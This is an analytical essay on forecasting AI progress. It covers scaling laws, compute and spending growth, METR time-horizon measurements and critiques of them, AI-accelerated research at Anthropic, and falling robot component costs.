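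Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. It treated growth rates as fixed numbers, which Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research identified as a cause of overconfidence. It is unclear whether 2031 is right, since nobody has yet confirmed any of the anchors. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based forecasts now center on the 2030s.

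### Does software follow hardware?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known objection to Kurzweil's dates in 2011. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves wrote that laws like Kurzweil's "will work until they don't," but they mainly argued that running existing programs faster would not make them intelligent. Somebody would have to write better programs, which in their view required a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to develop.

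Allen and Greaves also expected a "complexity brake," meaning the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought each was unlikely to succeed by 2045.

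Kurzweil replied that the combined progress of many projects is predictable even though individual projects are not, much as a gas behaves predictably although its particles move at random. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves feared. The genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections, so most of the structure must come from repeating a few patterns and from learning. He pointed out that much of AI had advanced without much insight into how the brain performs similar functions.

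Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, has weakened the Allen–Greaves argument. Language models learned to write essays and programs without anyone first working out the foundations of human cognition. Developers wrote fairly compact training programs, and the networks acquired most of their abilities from the data. Many of the methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got enough computing power, so in this respect software did follow hardware. Moravec noticed an early case in the 1990s. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built descriptions of letter shapes when computers ran at 10 million instructions a second, and began to learn from examples at 100 million.

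Kurzweil was wrong about how capable AI would be built, though. His 2005 book relied on reverse-engineering the brain, and his evidence that this would finish in time was that scanning resolution and brain databases were doubling every year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) objects that he never compared this progress with the pace of hardware or measured it in years. His forecast turned out better than his argument justified because progress came from a different kind of software, language models, to which brain scans contributed little.

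Allen and Greaves are still right that hardware alone is not enough. Algorithms have improved faster than chips have become cheaper, and that improvement came from people working on them. Forecasters can at least measure it, which neither side did in 2011.

### What more compute buys

Scaling laws are measured regularities that link a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its error (the "loss") is the average surprise at the token that actually follows. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

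L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The lowest possible error is 1.69, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are avoidable error, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D. If a developer divides it between model size and data to minimize error, the avoidable error is proportional to 1/C^0.154.

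| Training compute | Avoidable error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.45 | 2.14 |
| 10²³ | 0.32 | 2.01 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | 1.80 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining avoidable error, so cutting that error in half takes about 91 times as much compute. This takes 2.8 years if compute grows fivefold a year, or 11 years if it grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, 1.5-fold a year. The last two rows of the table extend the formula beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, which used less than 10²⁴ calculations.

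Exponential growth in compute can therefore produce steady rather than exponential progress. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index of AI capabilities since reasoning models appeared, while training compute multiplied. But how much improvement a point represents depends on how the index is built. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities grow linearly with time, exponentially, or somewhere in between, and note that simple scaling laws sometimes fail to hold.

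A small reduction in error can also make a model much more useful or barely change its usefulness. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes 12 percent of such jobs. At 95 percent it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Better prediction of people's names or rare spellings might lower the error by the same amount without making the model more useful. Training compute also leaves out the computing a finished model does while working on an answer. When developers began to increase this in 2024, the length of tasks that AI could complete started growing faster, which a forecast based on training error would have missed.

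### Where the growth in compute came from

Training compute for notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, mostly because developers spent more. For frontier language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four- to sixfold. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the remaining 3.4-fold growth must come from developers paying for more chips and using them for longer. Measured in doublings, cheaper hardware would account for a quarter of the growth and spending for three quarters.

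A breakdown by physical cause gives a similar answer. Epoch AI attributes about 40 percent of the growth to larger numbers of chips and about a third since 2018 to longer training runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for better chips. Cost estimates suggest a smaller role for spending. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts a roughly tenfold rise in the cost of the most expensive run between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. If that is right, either the largest runs have recently grown by less than fivefold a year or computing for them has become cheaper faster than chip prices suggest. The cost estimates are too uncertain to rule out either.

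Algorithmic progress adds to the gains from cheaper computing by reducing the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, whose work Cotra relied on, found that the best image-recognition program of 2019 needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, a landmark 2012 program, to perform equally well. The compute needed had therefore halved every 16 months. Later research put the gain at about threefold a year, and a 2025 estimate using many tests put it at sixfold. The rate depends on the task, because researchers find fewer improvements on easy tasks where they have already made the obvious ones.

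Genewein and colleagues multiply three rates to get the growth of effective compute. The ten-year gains and shares below follow from their figures.

| Source of growth | Yearly gain | Gain over ten years | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of hardware | 1.5-fold | 58-fold | 17% |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5-fold | 9,500-fold | 38% |
| Algorithms | 3-fold | 59,000-fold | 45% |
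| All three | 11-fold | 33 billion-fold | 100% |

They round the total down to tenfold a year. With the sixfold estimate for algorithms it would be more than twentyfold.

The falling price of computing, on which Kurzweil built his forecast, thus supplies about a sixth of the growth that now drives AI. The rest could stop for reasons unrelated to chips. Growth in AI researchers' computing power has stalled before. Moravec recalls that the computers available to them stayed at about a million instructions a second for some 35 years, until around 1990. Computing became far cheaper in that time, but laboratories used the savings to replace million-dollar machines with workstations costing tens of thousands. Anyone extrapolating AI from the price of computing would therefore have predicted rapid growth during a period when researchers' computing power was flat.

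The rapid growth since 2010 came partly from companies moving from small budgets to enormous ones, and a rise from a million dollars to a billion can happen only once.

### How long the inputs can keep multiplying

Money is the clearest limit on how long this growth can last. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Another five years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's annual spending to $41 trillion, more than US GDP. The table shows how soon one such company would reach $300 billion a year, about 1 percent of US GDP, and $3 trillion, about 10 percent.

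| Growth in yearly spending | Time to $300 billion | Time to $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.2 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.7-fold | 3.8 years | 8.1 years |

The slowest rate may be the most realistic for the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. With price-performance growing 1.5-fold a year, spending on chips would be growing about 1.7-fold, well below the decade's average.

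An optimist can answer that single training runs are still cheap. A run costing $500 million could grow 600-fold before it reached 1 percent of US GDP, the cap Cotra assumed. That would take a little over five years if spending on a run rises 3.4-fold a year, and about nine if it doubles each year. Companies would have to give training a larger share of their computing, leaving a smaller share for experiments and paying customers.

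Chip supply limits this shift. Training compute for the largest run grows fivefold a year while the total computing power of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold, so that run's share of the supply doubles annually. If the share were 1 percent today, it would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. After that, training compute could grow no faster than chip production, and it would have to slow earlier if some chips went to other uses.

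Lengthening training runs will stop helping even sooner. If a developer must finish by a fixed date, starting earlier gives the run more time but means using older hardware and algorithms and a smaller budget. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of T years has effective compute proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. At tenfold improvement a year, g is 2.3 and the best length is about five months. If only hardware and algorithms improve, at 4.5-fold a year, it is eight months. Epoch AI expects that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 because runs stop getting longer. Losing a third of the doublings in training compute would cut its growth from fivefold to 2.9-fold a year, unless developers made up for it with more chips.

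Electricity demand depends on how fast compute grows relative to chips' energy efficiency, which doubles about every 2.7 years (1.3-fold growth a year). If compute grows fivefold a year and a third of that growth still comes from longer runs, the power needed rises about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, demand for a single run would climb from one gigawatt to 25 gigawatts, about 5 percent of average US electricity use, in just under four years. If runs stop getting longer and chips have to supply all the growth, it would take about two and a half years. Developers can spread training over several sites to avoid overloading one local grid, but this doesn't reduce the total power needed.

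When compute rises fivefold, a well-balanced model needs only about 2.2 times as much data, so data runs short more slowly. If compute rises fivefold each year, ten times today's training text would last about three years. Genewein and colleagues think models may get past this limit fairly smoothly by learning from data they generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and less well where only people can judge it.

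These limits allow a wide range of outcomes. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could grow another 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, but they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by then. The table applies their growth rates and Hoffmann's formula to the next ten years.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Halvings of avoidable error |
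|---|---|---|
| All three sources continue | 33 billion-fold | 5.4 |
| Spending stops growing after three years | 53 million-fold | 3.9 |
| Spending stops growing now | 3.4 million-fold | 3.3 |
| Only price-performance improves | 58-fold | 0.9 |

On an optimistic reading of the table, AI would keep improving even if budgets froze, because algorithms contribute so much. The use of AI for work it can already do would also spread quickly as costs fell. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a given task falls by three quarters each year, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today will cost about $1,000 in ten years.

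Pessimists can object that the middle rows assume algorithms will improve threefold a year regardless of budgets. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so frozen budgets would probably slow algorithmic progress too, though AI that does some of the research could offset this. If algorithms improved at only the 1.3-fold rate Cotra assumed, ten years without spending growth would raise effective compute about 800-fold, enough for one and a half halvings.

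## Extrapolating measured AI performance

A forecast of a model's prediction error does not specify which jobs the model will be able to finish. Forecasters can instead measure what AI systems already accomplish and extrapolate from those measurements. Ordinary test scores are unsuitable for this because they cannot rise above 100 percent. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, which has no maximum.

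### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. *Time the humans.* METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. If there are no reliable times for a task, an expert estimates its length.
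2. *Test the model.* The model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. *Fit a curve for each model.* The chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))). METR picks the h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
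4. *Fit a line across models.* METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the slope.

The third step uses the logistic curve only to describe how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so it sets no limit on progress over time.

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 82 percent chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 30 percent chance of finishing a 48-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is only about 70 minutes.

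A model that fails a task will often fail it again, even if its average success rate on tasks of that length is 50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also differs from the time an AI spends working, since models usually finish several times faster than people. METR times people who have little background in each task, like new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time.

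### How fast the horizon has doubled

METR published its first results in March 2025. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The yearly growth in this table follows from the doubling times.

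| METR's estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The estimated growth in horizons since 2023 depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. Over two years, doubling every 165 days gives 21-fold growth, while doubling every 131 days gives 48-fold growth.

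The revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

By spring 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks in the suite, so few tasks could still distinguish between them. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

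In a research note, METR tested how much this estimate depended on details of the analysis. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced it to about seven hours. Changing the data so that the model had made no mistakes on tasks shorter than 15 minutes also lowered the estimate, from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve could then fall more steeply. In May, METR added a warning to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

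METR then built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and is near a 40-hour work week for the leading public models.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have no quick, automatic way to check whether a research idea was worth pursuing, so it is harder to train models for such work than for programming.

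### From a work week to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 40-hour horizon to a month-long one requires 2.06 doublings. That would take about seven months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 14 months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Leading models would therefore reach a month-long horizon in mid-2027 or early 2028, two to three years before the five-year limit METR's researchers gave in 2025.

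The calculation makes five assumptions:

- *The starting level is right.* If the true horizon is 2.3 times higher or lower than 40 hours, the seven months become three or twelve.
- *The pace holds.* The doubling time has to stay constant for two more doublings, which is a modest demand on a trend that has lasted since 2019.
- *Success half the time is enough.* Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was only a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. If that gap persists, a month-long horizon at 80 percent reliability comes about a year later at the recent rate. METR's alternative curve fits make the gap considerably smaller.
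- *Longer tasks get harder at the usual rate.* The step from a week to a month has to be about as difficult for AI as earlier fourfold steps.
- *The work resembles the test.* METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

The estimates range from three months, with the high starting level and the fast rate, to almost two years, with the low level and the slow rate. Even this wide range is useful to a company deciding whether to hire programmers for 2028, because all of it falls before the end of that year. The last assumption matters more to the company, since few month-long jobs come with complete instructions and an automatic score.

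### An S-curve fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data are as consistent with a slowdown as with exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

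They did not state the curve's ceiling, but it can be calculated from the inflection point, where a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for a model released in April 2025 and 109 minutes for one released in July. Doubling these gives a ceiling of roughly 3 to 3.5 hours.

They also proposed a model with two parts. A language model has a base ability, which comes mainly from its size and training data, and since late 2024 developers have also trained models to reason step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues multiply the two:

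horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The overall horizon stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then leveled off.

Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that multiplying S-curves that start at different times produces nearly exponential growth until the last one flattens. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, but they point out that another breakthrough as large as reasoning is not guaranteed.

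Ge and colleagues' comparison of how well the curves fit is less convincing because they squared the error in raw time. Overestimating an early GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon by a factor of two gives a squared error of 29, while missing a 173-minute horizon by just 20 percent gives about 1,200. The result therefore depends mostly on the last few models and very little on the years of growth before them. METR instead fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one.

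By this measure, the S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But they had fitted only the S-curve to minimize that error, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

Later measurements far exceeded the ceiling. METR had already estimated 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, although the range of error included 3 hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours. The November 2026 level of about 40 hours is more than ten times the ceiling.

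The two-part model allowed more growth, but probably not enough. METR's old trend would have reached a time horizon of about six hours by July 2026. If reasoning was about halfway to its ceiling by then and base ability had almost stopped growing, the combined ceiling would be around 12 hours.

These results rule out those particular ceilings, but they don't show that growth will stay exponential. The fitted S-curves put the inflection point too early, as S-curves fitted to early data usually do. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they have a point. METR's original trend also failed over this period, though it underestimated growth, and they had feared the opposite. Extending it from 173 minutes in November 2025 gives nine or ten hours a year later, about a quarter of what METR then measured with its new tasks.

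### Equal multiples are not equally hard

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that increasing AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's graph shows these tenfold gains as equal steps. They reanalyzed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, estimating how difficult each task was for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need.

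Difficulty barely rose with task length between two and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose at close to the steady rate METR assumes. A slight improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from four minutes to 15. Part of the growth after GPT-4 represents less progress than it appears to on the graph, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

The same could happen with longer tasks, in either direction. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, the horizon could pass 167 hours within weeks. If they are much more difficult, the horizon could stall even while models keep improving at the usual pace. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the steady relationship will continue beyond the tasks METR has tested.

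The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because noise tends to exaggerate extreme values. One correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

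*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a bias in the other direction. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

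But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the line on the logarithmic graph moves up without changing its slope. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the slope. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to the strongest experts, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

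A forecaster can rely on the growth rate more than on the level. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the level moves a forecast date by about four months.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends that started from different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is a tenth as long is 3.3 doublings behind, which is about one year of progress at the recent rate and about two years at the earlier rate.

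The method doesn't work in fields where the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI will fail at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found this, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically useful tasks. If a model fails at something a person does in seconds but succeeds at something that takes a person a day, its 50 percent horizon is nearly meaningless.

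Results from inside AI companies suggest that the gap can be large even in technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that others had extrapolated for current models with the companies' reports of how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. At the recent doubling rate, a constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, at least at OpenAI, and if that continues, no fixed delay can correct the forecast.

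The extrapolated horizons in his comparison could be too high even if METR measured its own tasks correctly, because they were converted into task lengths from a general index of AI capability. Research at a company also involves more background knowledge and vaguer goals than METR's tasks do. The companies' records are a better basis for forecasting when AI will do that research, even though they cover a much shorter period.

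### "5,000 times more capable"

The claim that AI will be "5,000 times more capable" by 2030 mistakes growth in the time horizon for an equal growth in capability. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 5,000-fold in 44 months, from November 2026 to the middle of 2030. Starting from 40 hours, it would reach 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of one person's work.

The trend would then predict that AI has an even chance of completing a self-contained software project that would take one expert a century. That would be extraordinary, but the horizon measures the length of a task, and capability does not grow in proportion to it. An engineer who can manage a month-long project is not 167 times as capable as a trainee who can handle an hour's work. Doing more short tasks does not lengthen the horizon either, because METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour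 task done 1,000 times.

Counting doublings is less misleading. The horizon has doubled about nine times since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, from four minutes to 40 hours, and a 5,000-fold increase would take about 12 more doublings. If each doubling required the same improvement in ability, the forecast would mean that AI improves about a third more between now and 2030 than it has since GPT-4.

### Epoch AI's capability index

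Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that also lets examiners compare students who took different tests. The simplest version assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If enough models have taken overlapping tests, the method can place all the models and questions on one scale.

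The index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks do, and harder tests can extend it when models master the old ones. But a point has no meaning outside the index. An employer can't tell from "fourteen points a year" which jobs AI can do, but can get at least a rough idea from "a 12-hour software task".

Epoch AI's index has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year, while METR's horizon has grown exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian reconcile these trends by calculating an ability score for each model from METR's own data. After a change of scale, the scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. An ability score that rises in equal steps therefore corresponds to a horizon that grows exponentially, so whether AI progress looks exponential depends partly on the unit of measurement.

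A high position on the index also doesn't guarantee good results at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the top two models both fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

### When AI speeds up AI research

All these projections assume that progress continues at its measured pace. That pace could change if AI begins to do a large share of AI research.

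METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is already accelerating AI R&D. METR's investigators saw internal data on training and computing and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index showed a speed-up of about 1.9 times. The investigators guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

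Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public data are less clear. Mowshowitz (2026) believes progress is speeding up, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise an unchanged rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

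METR's time horizons don't independently confirm the supposed recent acceleration at Anthropic, but they don't rule it out either. The January 2026 revision had already put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, using models released before or soon after the acceleration is supposed to have begun. The November estimate is slower, at 3.6 months (about 110 days), but it comes from different tasks, so the difference doesn't show a slowdown.

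If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, and AI is mainly speeding up the algorithms. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast.
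2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers' labor. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor must speed up four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary speed-up is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate about a twelvefold speed-up, which is close to Cotra's result. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and the calculation depends heavily on assuming that labor and experiments matter equally.

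### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, each doubling takes less time than the last. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", changed its forecast mainly because of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

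They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

| What they extrapolated | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

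The methods' agreement is less reassuring than it looks because they share much of their evidence. Most of that evidence comes from one company, and two of the rows depend on staff estimates or on figures that Anthropic chose to publish. The full model also has a poor recent record. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 at under 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues investigated why but reached no firm conclusion. Discarding the runs that do not match the new evidence makes the model fit the present but does not correct whatever caused the error.

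The case for an early date is still serious. Several of the simple extrapolations give dates in 2027 or 2028 even without any further speed-up from automation. To put the date much later, a skeptic has to argue that METR's estimate is wrong or that something will soon slow progress.

### The case for diminishing returns

Several things could slow AI progress. First, new ideas get harder to find, as they did for Moore's law. The number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so AI has to speed up research more and more just to maintain the faster pace, as Cotra acknowledges.

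The supply of computing power for experiments is another constraint. At the growth rates in the previous section, algorithms contribute 45 percent of the growth in effective compute and hardware contributes 55 percent. Under Cotra's square-root rule, effective compute grows at 0.55 + 0.45 × √(speed-up of researchers) times its normal rate. A tenfold speed-up gives about twice the normal rate, which matches METR's estimate. A hundredfold speed-up gives only about five times the normal rate, even if ideas don't get harder to find. The gain is even smaller if experiments matter more than labor.

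Judgment may be the main bottleneck. Choosing which experiments to run is the kind of work models did worst at in METR's November tests. If AI writes code a hundred times faster while people still decide what to try, those decisions will soon limit the pace of research.

Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Diminishing returns also might not appear until the easy gains from automation are gone.

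To see how much the disagreement matters, suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the same time, or 10 percent more.

| Each doubling takes | Time from 40 to 167 hours | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less time | 7.0 months | unlimited |
| The same time | 7.4 months | about 1,000-fold |
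| 10 percent more time | 7.8 months | about 150-fold |

In the first case, the doubling times add up to 36 months (3.6 divided by 0.1), so the formula reaches infinity after three years. Real growth would hit some limit before then. The three cases' forecast dates for reaching a month-long horizon differ by less than four weeks, which is much less than the error from not knowing the current horizon. Data from the next few doublings will therefore hardly distinguish the cases, although they lead to very different outcomes by the end of 2029.

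## Robots and digital manufacturing

METR's tasks take place on a computer. A robot also has to move and grip things, so its cost and skill depend on motors, gears, batteries and practice in the physical world. If exponential growth in computing carries over to whatever a processor controls, all of these should improve at computing's pace.

### What the parts of a robot cost

The average industrial robot arm sold in North America cost about $112,000 in 1990, $60,000 in 2005 and $53,000 in 2019, not adjusted for inflation. The arms also became faster and more precise. Adjusted for quality, a robot cost less than a quarter as much in 2005 as in 1990, a fall of about 9 percent a year. Robohub reports a similar total fall of around 80 percent, from a study of robots and employment.

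Part of that fall was assumed. The statisticians who built the quality-adjusted index gave the control unit, usually a computer, a fifth of the weight, and they took its price decline from the US index of computer prices. Even if the control unit's price had dropped to zero, the mechanical parts must have become roughly 7 percent cheaper a year to produce the total fall. That pace has probably not lasted. Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Robot Quality*, found that the quality of Japanese robots improved about 3 percentage points a year more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

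Batteries have done better on price. Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF gives an average pack price of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of 16 percent a year. In 2026 the price rose 5 percent to $117, only the second annual increase in the series, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, attributes the increase to demand for energy storage and disrupted trade. The increase hardly matters for a humanoid robot, whose battery holds about two kilowatt-hours and would cost about $230 at the 2026 price. Robot makers care more about the battery's weight, which limits how long the robot can run.

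Some sensors have fallen in price as fast as chips. In the early 2010s, a top-of-the-range lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, cost about $75,000. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced a lidar for cars at under $200 for 2025. The older device scanned in every direction, while the new one covers only the area in front of it, but four of the new ones would still cost almost 99 percent less.

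| Part | Evidence | Yearly price change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | AI chips, 2023–2025 | −33% |
| Sensors | Lidar, about 2012–2025 | about −37% |
| Batteries | Packs, 2010–2025 | −16% |
| Motors, gears and frame | Implied by industrial robots, 1990–2005, adjusted for quality | about −7% |
| Assembly | Pay per employee in OECD countries, 1990–2004, before inflation | +5% |

The assembly row overstates the rise in cost, because workers also came to assemble more per hour.

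Suppose a robot costs $50,000, including $10,000 for computing. If the price of computing falls by a third each year and nothing else changes, the robot costs $40,000 + $10,000/1.49^t after t years. The table compares this with the cost under two other assumptions.

| Year | Only computing gets cheaper | Other parts also fall 5% a year | Whole robot falls at computing's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
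| 5 | $41,400 | $32,300 | $6,800 |
| 10 | $40,200 | $24,100 | $930 |
| 20 | $40,000 | $14,300 | $17 |

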